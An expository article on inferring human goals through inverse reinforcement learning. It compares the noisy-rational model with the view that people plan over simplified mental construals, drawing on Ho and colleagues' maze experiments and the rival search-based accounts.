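# Modeling human demonstrators as planning over simplified mental representations

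## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what the person does. It developed in machine learning and is closely related to problems in economics and cognitive science. IRL is hard because the same action can have different explanations. For example, someone waiting to cross a busy road might stand in the bike lane. A naive onlooker might think the person is trying to get hit by a bicycle, as *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) points out, but more likely the person has not noticed the lane. To infer what the person wants, the onlooker has to assume something about how wants turn into actions.

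Engineers care about inferring goals from behavior because they often cannot write down what a machine should aim for. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning branches of the subject, borrows the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody has a ready formula for how well the scrambling is going, but a person can demonstrate the task, and the robot can try to infer the goal from the demonstration.

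Most of this work is based on the assumption that people plan on the task as it really is and make random errors. A rival assumption from cognitive science is that people plan well, but on a simplified picture of the task that leaves things out. Researchers call this picture a construal.

### States, rewards and the inference

The demonstrator is the person whose behavior is observed, and the observer is the person or system that draws inferences from it. Both branches of the field describe the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, such as where the person stands, where the bicycles are, and what the traffic light shows. An action $a$ is something the person can do in that state. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability that action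 $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ measures how much the demonstrator wants to take action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

People act with an eye to what comes later, so the reward of a single step is not enough. The expected value of following a policy from state $s$ adds up everything that follows:

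$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the value of one action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead. This value is usually written $Q$, but we write $Q_{R,T}(s,a)$ to show that it depends on both the reward function $R$ and the dynamics $T$. The dependence on the dynamics turns out to be important.

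Ordinary reinforcement learning runs forward, from a known reward function to a good policy. IRL runs backward. The observer has a record $\zeta$ of states and actions and wants the reward function behind it. Rane and colleagues write this as Bayesian inference:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)=\frac{P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)},\qquad P(\zeta\mid R)=\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions. For each candidate $R$, the observer calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if the demonstrator had that reward function, then shifts belief toward the candidates that make those actions probable. The psychological assumptions are all in $\pi_{R,T}$, which must specify how a person with reward function $R$ would behave.

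### The noisy-rational model

If an observer models the demonstrator as a perfect planner, the obvious first choice, a single mistake by the demonstrator will make the observer permanently rule out the true reward function. A perfect planner always takes an action with the highest value, so the mistake has probability zero under that reward function.

The usual repair is to let the demonstrator err, but to make bad errors rarer than small ones:

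$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q_{R,T}(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q_{R,T}(s,a')\}}$$

The noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, assumes that a demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its value, a formula called softmax. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 0.73 at $\beta=1$ and 0.95 at $\beta=3$. At $\beta=0$ the probability is 0.5, because value has no effect on the choice. Only the difference between the values matters, so values of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities.

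Invented numbers can illustrate how the formula works at the street corner. Suppose that waiting in the bike lane saves some walking, worth 1 point, but carries a one in ten chance of being hit by a bicycle. Waiting on the sidewalk is worth 0. The observer considers two reward functions. In the first, a collision is worth −50 points to the demonstrator, so the lane is worth $1-5=-4$. In the second, the demonstrator enjoys collisions, at 10 points each, so the lane is worth $1+1=2$. At $\beta=1$, a demonstrator with the first reward function stands in the lane with probability 0.018, and one with the second does so with probability 0.88. If the observer starts out 99 percent sure that the person hates collisions, seeing them in the lane once raises the probability that they enjoy collisions from 1 percent to 33 percent. A second sighting raises it to 96 percent. The arithmetic is correct,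 but the conclusion is implausible because the formula uses the true chance of a collision and doesn't allow for a person who is unaware of it.

The same rule covers much more than watching people move about. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly every kind of human feedback as a noisy-rational choice from some set of options. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When a person switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and letting it carry on, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. And when a person compares two trajectories, there are exactly two options, which reduces the formula to

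$$P(\text{first over second})=\frac{\exp\{\beta r_1\}}{\exp\{\beta r_1\}+\exp\{\beta r_2\}}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-\beta(r_1-r_2)\}}$$

With $\beta$ set to 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It is now widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a language model's answers to train it further. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a question about who South Africa's president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check for recent changes, and the person preferred that answer. A reward model, typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, learns from many such pairs. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative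 to the other's until the formula gives the observed preferences a high probability. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the most common objective for reward models, and warns that raters work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), $\beta$ is usually one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The paper proposes adjusting $\beta$ so that less trustworthy comparisons carry less weight. Doubts about the noisy-rational model therefore apply to a very widely used method.

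Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an observer has to guess which options a demonstrator was choosing from, and that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. This problem doesn't arise in a comparison, where the observer put the options on the screen. For example, if a demonstrator never noticed a shortcut, an observer might wrongly infer that they chose not to take it.

### Why the model has lasted

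The noisy-rational model is too defensible to dismiss as a convenience that psychologists refuted decades ago. Rane and colleagues come close to dismissing it this way when they call the assumption of optimal or noisy-optimal behavior false and cite Herbert Simon, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

The economist John Rust supplied the central piece of this method in the 1980s, building on Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices. In Rust's model, the demonstrator makes no errors. Two people in what looks to the observer like the same state act differently because each knows something the observer doesn't, such as a sore knee, a friend across the road, or a mood. The term $\varepsilon(a)$ is the extra reward that these hidden influences attach to action $a$ at that moment. The demonstrator knows every $\varepsilon(a)$ and takes whichever action has the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, so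 nothing about the choice is random. The observer doesn't know the $\varepsilon$ terms and can only work out how often each action will have the largest total.

The answer depends on how the hidden influences vary. Rust assumed that each follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, with a common spread $\sigma$. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, and so with two actions

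$$P\big(Q_1+\varepsilon_1\ge Q_2+\varepsilon_2\big)=P\big(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1\le Q_1-Q_2\big)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(Q_1-Q_2)/\sigma\}}$$

This is the noisy-rational formula with $\beta=1/\sigma$, and it extends to any number of actions. Here, a lower $\beta$ means that the observer is missing more, rather than that the demonstrator is sloppier.

The derivation also determines how the demonstrator should value future states. The demonstrator doesn't yet know the hidden influences on a future choice but will see them before acting, and being able to respond to them adds to the state's value. That value is $V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$. With action values of 2 and 1 and $\sigma=1$, it is about 2.31, slightly more than the higher action value, because the second action will sometimes turn out to be better.

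The same formula can be derived in other ways. Jeon and colleagues start from a demonstrator who settles for good enough, with an average reward within some distance of the best possible. Of all the choice rules that fit this description, the noisy-rational rule adds the least structure, and a more easily satisfied demonstrator has a lower $\beta$. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2015 result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay about a person for whom gathering information takes effort, and who decides how much to gather before choosing. That person's choices also take the softmax form. The result covers a single choice and does not extend easily to a sequence of them, but it suggests that limited attention and the noisy-rational formula can be compatible.

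Gumbel influences also give exact expressions for the choice probabilities and the value of a state, whereas normally distributed influences would force the observer to approximate both numerically. Learning is simple to describe when the reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance or road type. The observer compares the feature totals that the demonstrators accumulated with those that the current model would accumulate, and adjusts the weights by the difference until the totals agree. Noisy records do little harm because the model gives every action some probability. Some of the earliest IRL methods instead looked for a reward function under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a margin, and they worked poorly when the demonstrators were only fairly good.

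Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) want to replace the assumption of unlimited attention, but in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* they give a fair account of why researchers have kept assuming that people act near-optimally. That assumption supports algorithms that scale and predictions that carry over to new situations, and until recently there was no equally general theory of human limits.

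Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL than a route model in Google Maps. They report that it has 360 million parameters, used 110 million trips, and improved routes by 16 to 24 percent. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues built the model and described it in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Its states are about 200 million road segments, its actions are turns, and its demonstrations are trips that users took with navigation switched on. Most of the parameters are individual rewards, one for each connection in the road network. Learning rewards rather than a policy makes the system workable, because a policy would need separate instructions for every destination, while the same rewards can be used for all of them. The system can compute the rewards once, store them, and run a fast path search for each request.

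"Better" here means that the recommended route more often exactly matched the one the traveler took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose to about 50 percent, from about 43 percent for a baseline that combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24 percent figure is for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, for which the team had no worldwide data. These are large gains on a mature product, but they measure how well the model predicts routes, and a model can predict well while being wrong about what people want.

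In Nottingham, the map data used by Barnes and colleagues listed a stretch of road as private property because it has a gate. The gate is never closed, and drivers went through. The model had no way to conclude that the map was wrong, so it gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which made its recommendations correct. The drivers did not value the gate itself. They knew something about the road that was missing from the observer's model, and the learned reward made up for the missing information. In the bike lane example, the observer knows about a danger that the demonstrator missed, but the difference in knowledge still distorts the inferred reward. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect what users truly prefer.

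They also found that the best version applied the noisy-rational rule only to the next ten steps and used a plain best-path search beyond them. They guess that travelers weigh many paths nearby and approximate the rest. The improvement in accuracy was tiny (50.3 percent of driving routes matched in the test cities, against 50.1 percent when the rule covered whole journeys), so this is only a hint about human planning. The shorter horizon also cut training time substantially, which alone would justify using it.

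### Whose dynamics enter the formula

The defense so far does not address the subscript $T$. Rust's demonstrator knows things the observer does not, but still has correct beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. They note that even methods that never specify a transition function rely on it, because those methods learn from what actually happened after each action and assume the demonstrator expected those outcomes.

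The rival assumption changes that one thing. Write $\tilde T$ for the dynamics in the demonstrator's simplified picture of the task. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\{\beta\,Q_{R,\tilde T}(s,a)\}\qquad\text{in place of}\qquad \pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\{\beta\,Q_{R,T}(s,a)\}$$

Both use the same reward function and choice rule. In the street corner example, $\tilde T$ describes a world with no bicycles in the lane. Standing there is then worth 1 point to both the collision-hater and the collision-lover, so each does it with probability 0.73, and seeing the person there gives the observer no evidence about their attitude to collisions. The observer's probability for the absurd hypothesis that the person likes collisions stays at its initial 1 percent, however many mornings the observer watches.

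Reddy, Dragan and Levine had already used this form in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) for people whose beliefs about physics are wrong. Someone who hits a tennis ball into the net or skids on an icy road may be acting sensibly given a mistaken mental model of the ball or the ice. Rane and colleagues use the same form for people whose mental models leave something out, and infer the reward function and the construal together.

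Both groups keep $\beta$, so their demonstrators still make random errors, but relative to their own picture of the task. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the demonstrator instead draws a construal by a softmax rule that makes more useful and simpler construals more likely, and then acts optimally within it. Conversely, the noisy-rational model can represent inattention, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where simulated demonstrators put a weight of 50 or 80 on the features they are optimizing and zero on the rest. Both sides therefore accept that people make errors, but they disagree about whose model of the world belongs in the formula.

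Assuming noisier choices can sometimes account for behavior caused by a wrong world model, but it makes the person's other behavior harder to explain. If the observer lowers $\beta$ to 0.1, the model predicts that the collision-hater stands in the lane 40 percent of the time, so seeing them there is much weaker evidence that they don't mind collisions. But the same $\beta$ governs everything else the person does, and someone who crosses on green, pays for coffee and finds the way home does not seem to choose nearly at random. The noisy-rational formula also never makes a worse action more likely than a better one, whatever the value of $\beta$, so it cannot represent a collision-hater who stands in the lane on most mornings. Rust's hidden influences do not help, because the derivation has them vary afresh from one moment to the next, while a person who does not know about the bike lane makes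 the same mistake every day. That repetition can help an observer with enough data distinguish a blind spot from random error.

The rival formula is so loosely constrained that an observer can use it to explain nearly any behavior. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, a reward function has 400 numbers, while an unrestricted transition function has 39,600 that can vary independently. When Reddy and colleagues used demonstrations of only one task, their method could explain a person's behavior by supposing that the person expected every action to lead straight to the goal. To get sensible answers, they needed either several tasks with known rewards or a restriction that kept the inferred beliefs near reality. An observer who knows neither the rewards nor the beliefs often cannot use behavior alone to separate the two.

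In an August 2026 survey of the field, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or on distinguishing an inability to optimize from mistaken beliefs. To be useful, the assumption that people plan over simplified representations needs a theory of which simplifications they make. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed one, called value-guided construal, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Under this theory, people choose the representation of a task that best balances usefulness and simplicity.

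## What people leave out when they plan a route

Value-guided construal applies a wider idea in psychology to the way people represent a task. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a method that starts from the assumption that people make the best use they can of limited time, memory and attention. A psychologist using the method defines the problem a person faces, lists the mental operations the person could use and what each one costs, and works out which way of thinking gives the best result net of its cost. The psychologist then compares the predictions with what real people do and, if they don't match, revises the assumptions and tries again. The best way of thinking $h$, out of those a human brain can carry out, is the one that maximizes

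$$\mathbb E[\text{utility of the result of }h]-\mathbb E[\text{cost of thinking with }h]$$

Suppose someone who hopes to win at least \$5 can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is above \$5, the person may take it without looking at the remaining five. They might miss a better gamble, but this can still be the best policy when thinking takes time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution and learning have already solved the maximization problem for most everyday decisions, so people don't have to solve it in their heads, which would itself take a lot of thought. They also say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

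Most research on planning has focused on how planners save effort when searching for a plan. In the tradition that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon founded, a chess player has a complete representation of the board, pieces and rules, and saves effort by examining only some of the possible sequences of moves. Ho and colleagues focus on how planners save effort by simplifying the representation itself. They compare this simplified representation, which they call a construal, to a map. A satellite photograph of a town shows every tree and parked car, while a map shows only what its user needs, so a cyclist and a driver need different maps of the same streets.

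### A construal and its value

In this theory, a task is a collection of cause-effect relations. In a living room, for example, walking toward the couch leads to bumping into it, and pulling on the coffee table moves the table. A construal $c$ is the subset of these relations that a person plans with. Each relation $\phi$ gives a number to every possible next state $s'$, and multiplying the numbers for the relations in the construal gives the dynamics that the person expects:

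$$T_c(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\prod_{\phi\in c}\phi(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{x}\prod_{\phi\in c}\phi(x\mid s,a)}$$

Dividing by the denominator, a sum over every possible next state $x$, rescales the products to add up to 1. In a maze, the relation for ordinary movement gives an arrow key a 0.99999 chance of moving the walker one square and a 0.00001 chance of leaving the walker in place. The relation for an obstacle assigns zero to any move into the obstacle's squares. If the construal includes the obstacle, the product for entering it is zero, so staying put is the only outcome left, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.00001 to 1. If the construal leaves the obstacle out, the person expects to walk through it.

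$T_c$ is a special case of $\tilde T$, the demonstrator's simplified dynamics. The states, actions and rewards are those of the real task, so a person who simplifies in this way still wants the same things. The theory also allows far fewer beliefs than an unrestricted model would, since a maze with seven obstacles has only $2^7=128$ construals.

A person finds the best plan for the construal, $\pi_c$, but has to carry it out in the real world. Someone who planned around the coffee table and forgot the couch expects an easy walk and then trips. Ho and colleagues therefore score each plan by what it would earn in the real task. This is the return $U(\pi_c)$, the value of following $\pi_c$ from the starting state under the true dynamics $T$. The value of representation subtracts a cost for complexity:

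$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of relations in the construal. In the mazes, the walker loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal, so the formula penalizes keeping one obstacle in mind as much as walking one extra step. Ho and colleagues chose this penalty because it needs few assumptions about how people compute plans. They did not measure it, and its size relative to the penalty for a step affects which obstacles the theory predicts people will leave out.

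People are also not expected to pick the best construal every time. The probability of each construal follows the softmax rule, this time applied to ways of seeing the task instead of actions:

$$P(c)=\frac{\exp\{\mathrm{VOR}(c)/\alpha\}}{\sum_{c'}\exp\{\mathrm{VOR}(c')/\alpha\}}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ makes the choice more reliable. The probability that a person has a given obstacle in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. This is the number to compare with data.

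### An example with two obstacles

In a hypothetical maze, obstacle A blocks the route that looks most direct. A person who notices it goes around and reaches the goal in 10 steps, for a return of −10. A person who misses it wastes four steps bumping into it and ends with −14. Obstacle B is in a corner that no sensible route passes through, so noticing it doesn't affect the person's route or return.

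| Construal | Return in the real maze | Obstacles included | Value of representation | Probability at $\alpha=0.1$ | Probability at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −14 | 0 | −14 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| A only | −10 | 1 | −11 | above 0.999 | 0.70 |
| B only | −14 | 1 | −15 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| A and B | −10 | 2 | −12 | below 0.001 | 0.26 |

Noticing A takes 1 point of effort and saves 4 points, so the best construal contains A alone. Including B would give the same route for an extra point of effort. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value Ho and colleagues fixed before collecting data, a person almost always has A in mind and almost never B. With $\alpha$ at 1, the chances are 0.95 for A and 0.27 for B.

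Some omissions are far worse than losing four steps. A plan in this model is a fixed rule for what to do on each square, so a walker whose plan leads straight into an ignored obstacle presses the same key forever. With the study's discount of 0.99 per step, that plan scores −100.

In a plain-language account of the theory, Ho and colleagues suggest asking which obstacles would change the best route if they were removed. That test gives the right answer for A and B, but its answer can differ from the formula's. Suppose two obstacles block the same tempting shortcut, one behind the other. Removing either one leaves the shortcut closed, so the test selects neither. But a person who ignores both will walk into a dead end. Under the formula, the best construal contains exactly one of the two, and it doesn't matter which. Two people with the same goal and mental effort could therefore remember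 different obstacles.

### What people remembered of the mazes

To test the theory, Ho and colleagues recruited people online and had them move a circle through mazes with the arrow keys. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a fixed cross of black walls at the center and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each maze if they reached the goal without pausing too long. A green square on the goal shrank and vanished if they took more than five seconds to make the first move or more than one second between later moves.

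In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated twelve mazes. After each maze, they saw it again with each of its seven obstacles highlighted in turn, and answered "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale. This gave ratings for 84 obstacles. Obstacles with a high predicted probability of being in the construal got higher ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation in the prediction.

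The obstacles stayed on the screen while people moved, so the ratings could have reflected what people passed on the way. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first step but still blocked movement, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. On a random half of the trials, the questions came after only two steps. The effect was slightly smaller, at 0.115 overall and 0.106 when the questions came early.

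Self-reported awareness is weak evidence of what someone was thinking. People have to remember how aware they were, and they might call an obstacle memorable because it looks important now. Ho and colleagues raised this problem with their own measure and designed a harder test. They built four "critical" mazes containing obstacles that matter a lot for choosing a route but are far from the best one. For example, an obstacle might close off the other side of the maze, so that a good planner turns away from it at the start. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember these obstacles, whereas they should forget them if they remember only what is close to their path.

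A group of 156 people did each critical maze twice. Half of them took a recall test, in which they saw the empty grid with one green and one yellow obstacle, had to choose the one that had been in the maze, and rated their confidence. The model predicted how likely people were to include each obstacle in their mental representation of the maze. For each standard deviation increase in this prediction, the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled, and people were also more confident about obstacles with higher predictions. The other half rated how aware they had been of the obstacles, with similar results.

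### Looking and walking without planning

People might remember an obstacle because it catches the eye or because they moved past it, whether or not it was part of a plan. Two control groups took the same recall test without having to plan a route. In the perception control, 88 people looked at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear. Each saw a pattern for as long as an original participant had studied it before moving. In the execution control, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the exact path an original participant had taken, so they made the same moves without choosing them.

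Ho and colleagues then tested whether value-guided construal still predicted the planners' answers after taking into account how well the two control groups did on each obstacle. It did for every measure, but the effect shrank much more for some measures than for others. The coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 for recall accuracy, but from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence and from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness. Well over half of the apparent effect on confidence and awareness thus overlaps with the responses of people who only looked or walked. Recall accuracy is therefore the best evidence in the study that planning shaped what people remembered.

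The controls give weaker evidence about which part of planning improved memory. Someone waiting for a red dot has no reason to learn where the obstacles are, and someone following breadcrumbs has no reason to look at a distant one. Since neither group searched for a route, the planners could have remembered more because they chose a simplified picture of the maze, or because they tried out routes mentally and ran into obstacles along the way.

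Another version of the task revealed part of this process by hiding each obstacle until participants moved the mouse over it. The start, the goal and the central walls were always visible. Once participants started walking, they could no longer reveal obstacles. Ho and colleagues recorded whether people looked at each obstacle and for how long, with 167 people on the original twelve mazes and 179 on the four critical ones. A rise of one standard deviation in the prediction for an obstacle roughly doubled the odds that someone would look at it. Among the obstacles people did look at, the same rise was associated with about 17 percent more viewing time in the original mazes and 45 percent more in the critical ones.

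Moving a mouse is closer in time to planning than answering questions afterwards, but this method fits the theory less well, because the theory describes someone who can see the whole maze while choosing among construals. In this version, people cannot tell that an obstacle is irrelevant until they have looked at it, so even a perfect value-guided planner would sometimes have to reveal obstacles and then ignore them. Looking at an obstacle is therefore stronger evidence that a person considered it than that they included it in the construal they used to plan.

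### Uneven memory as a by-product of search

The most serious rival explanation is based on the older view of planning. A person could have the full maze available, examine routes in order of how promising they seem, and stop after finding a good one. They would then remember the obstacles they encountered while imagining those routes and forget the rest, without choosing what to represent.

Ho and colleagues tested two standard search algorithms as models of such a person. Both started with optimistic estimates of the distance to the goal that accounted for the central walls but not the obstacles. The first repeatedly simulates walks from the start toward the goal and corrects its estimates along the way, so it can spend many steps in a dead end before the corrected estimates make another route look better. The second keeps a growing map of the squares it has examined and can leave a dead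 end quickly. They ran each algorithm 200 times on each maze and counted how often it ran into an obstacle between its current square and the goal.

The search algorithms and value-guided construal lead to different predictions about memory. A searcher should remember obstacles near the start, especially those in dead ends that looked promising, whether or not they affect the final route. A value-guided planner should remember only the obstacles that affect the route, however far they are from the start.

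The two search scores were among ten alternative predictors. Two others came from theories of how people represent the layout of a space. One was the distance from each obstacle to a bottleneck, a narrow passage between two regions of the maze. The other was how much each obstacle overlaps with the squares a person would cross if there were no obstacles. The remaining six concerned position and timing, such as the distance from an obstacle to the goal or to the path the person took.

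For this comparison, Ho and colleagues used a more flexible version of their theory that lets a person revise the construal while planning. Adding an obstacle carries a 1-point penalty and dropping one carries none, so an obstacle that affects only the first few moves gets less attention than one that matters for most of the route. They put all the predictors into one statistical model for each measure and removed them one at a time. The table gives the resulting increase in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is higher when a model fits badly or includes unnecessary predictors. A large increase means that the predictor helped explain the data in a way the others did not, while an increase near zero means that the others explained the data about as well without it.

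| Measure | Without construal | Without the strongest other predictor | Without the stronger search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 (distance to path taken) | 30 |
| Awareness, obstacles hidden while walking | 280 | 508 (distance to path taken) | 0 |
| The same, stopped after two steps | 204 | 244 (distance to best path) | 1 |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 (distance to path taken) | −1 |
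| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 9 (distance to center of maze) | 1 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 (distance to path taken) | 1 |
| Looked at or not, original mazes | 292 | 163 (distance to best path) | 95 |
| Viewing time, original mazes | 175 | 113 (distance to bottleneck) | 11 |
| Looked at or not, critical mazes | 181 | 94 (overlap with open route) | 13 |
| Viewing time, critical mazes | 249 | 38 (distance to center of maze) | 13 |

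The ten rows cover nine measures, because the second and third rows split one measure by when the questions were asked. Construal was the most important predictor in seven rows. In the critical mazes, which were designed to separate relevance from closeness, no other predictor was nearly as important for recall. The two search scores added almost nothing to the prediction of any memory measure, and construal contributed more than they did even on the mouse measures.

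In the original mazes, however, an obstacle's closeness to the path explained people's awareness of it better than construal did. The same pattern appeared, by a smaller margin, when people had taken only two steps, so it was not just a result of walking past the obstacles. A later maze study, *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, also found that closeness governs what is available for planning, and revised the theory to allow for it.

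The abstract of the 2022 paper states that people "optimally balance" complexity and usefulness, which is a stronger claim than these results support. After Ho and colleagues tuned four noise settings separately for each measure, the predictions accounted for 87 percent of the variation between obstacles in average recall accuracy, 53 percent for awareness in the first experiment, and 30 percent for viewing time in the original mazes. The theory clearly predicts some of what people attend to, but the results are also consistent with people choosing their construals by a method that takes less computation and often gives the same answer.

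Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. Their planner begins with a picture that contains only the start, the goal and the central walls. It finds a path through this picture and simulates walking along it, checking each next square against the maze on the screen. If the next square is inside an obstacle, the planner adds that obstacle to the picture and finds a new path. Obstacles it added long ago may drop out of memory. The planner never compares one simplified picture with another, so the picture it ends up with is a by-product of search.

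Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the maze experiments and found that their model correlated better with people's responses than value-guided construal did on all nine measures. The difference was large for whether people looked at an obstacle, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in the original mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical mazes. It was small for recall accuracy, at 0.95 against 0.93, and the two models' predictions of recall accuracy correlated with each other at 0.95.

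Hidden obstacles force everyone to discover the maze piece by piece, as the search model does, which makes the gap in the mouse experiments less surprising. The search model's settings were also tuned separately for each measure. In six of the nine cases, the best settings make the search favor squares farther from the goal, which is an odd way to look for a route. These fits show that search can produce the observed pattern of memory, which removes much of the earlier case against search as an explanation. They don't settle which account of the recall data is right.

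Another argument against value-guided construal does not depend on the fits. To know exactly how good a construal is, a person has to know how its plan would turn out in the full maze. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing many construals this way takes more work than planning once with every obstacle included, so simplifying no longer saves effort. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by going through every construal of each maze. The calculation shows what an ideal planner with limited attention would represent, and they say it is not meant to describe what happens in people's heads. They leave how people find or learn good construals for later work.

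Lieder and Griffiths' appeal to evolution and learning is only a partial answer. Every maze was new, so nobody could have learned the right construal for it in advance. But people could have learned a general procedure for finding useful construals, and looking for obstacles along an imagined path might be such a procedure. The two accounts would then be less opposed than they seem, because one would describe what a good simplification achieves and the other how people get close to it. Ho and colleagues also describe search and construal as complementary, since a person could search for a route within a simplified picture.

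The difference between the accounts still matters to an observer who wants to know what a demonstrator left out. If two routes look equally short but one is blocked near the far end, a value-guided planner has the obstacle in mind, while a planner who adds obstacles during search has it in mind only if they tried the blocked route first. Two people may therefore both take the open route when only one of them knows that the other route is closed.

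### Simplifications that leave no trace in the route

The mazes are well suited to isolating the choice of what to represent. In the memory experiments, everything a person needed to know was on the screen while they planned, so if they overlooked an obstacle, it was not because it was hidden. Everyone also had the same known goal. But the mazes are much simpler than most places where people make plans. They have seven movable obstacles, nothing moves except the walker, and every obstacle just blocks the way. The study did not examine how time pressure or the effort of computing a plan would change the construals people form.

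An observer doing IRL would also have much less evidence than the experimenters, who asked people what they remembered or tracked where they pointed a mouse. An observer of ordinary behavior usually sees only the actions. In the two-obstacle maze, a person who notices only A saves effort but takes the same ten steps as a person who notices both A and B. An observer using the noisy-rational model would expect that route too, and would infer the goal correctly without knowing that the person had ignored B.

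When noticing obstacles takes little effort, the theory should lead us to expect that ignoring them makes routes only slightly longer. If noticing an obstacle carries the same penalty as one step, an ideal planner ignores it only when doing so wastes less than a step. Suppose noticing an obstacle would shorten the route from 10.5 steps to 10, on average. Leaving it out gives a value of −10.5, and including it gives −11 after the penalty, so the planner leaves it out and takes an extra half step on average. An observer who assumes the planner considered the whole maze will see a small inefficiency and can easily treat it as noise.

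The person standing in the bike lane makes a much larger mistake. In the invented numbers for that example, someone who hates collisions gets an expected −4 by standing in the lane and 0 by standing on the sidewalk. If keeping the bicycles in mind subtracts 1 point, noticing them gives a value of −1, so someone choosing the best construal would notice them and stay on the sidewalk. Value-guided construal can explain why the person is in the lane only if noticing the bicycles subtracts more than 4 points, or if the person is using a construal that is worse than the best one available.

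## How simplified pictures form and when they mislead

People sometimes plan with a construal that isn't the best available, partly because it has worked well so far. Psychologists have studied a version of this since the 1940s, when Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People tend to miss this because they think of the box only as a container for tacks, which is called functional fixedness. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho points out that the participants did think about the problem. They tried melting the candle onto the wall or tacking it there, and they accepted the right answer once they saw it.

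### Notches that people stop noticing

Ho, Jonathan Cohen and Thomas Griffiths built a planning task around functional fixedness in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023). Participants found their way through mazes made of blocks with notches that could serve as passages. They could plan with a simple picture in which every block is solid, or with a more detailed one that includes the notches. Ho compares this to walking through a city, where pedestrians usually treat a building as one large obstacle, although it is a network of rooms and hallways they might be able to walk through.

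In two preregistered online studies, 377 and 294 adults navigated twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. In the early mazes, the notches in the blocks were of little use, and people simplified by ignoring them. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people tended to keep treating the blocks as solid. Ho's slides for the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial* give a coefficient for training condition of −1.90 (standard error 0.17) in the group of 377. The effect weakened somewhat over later trials, which suggests that some people adapted.

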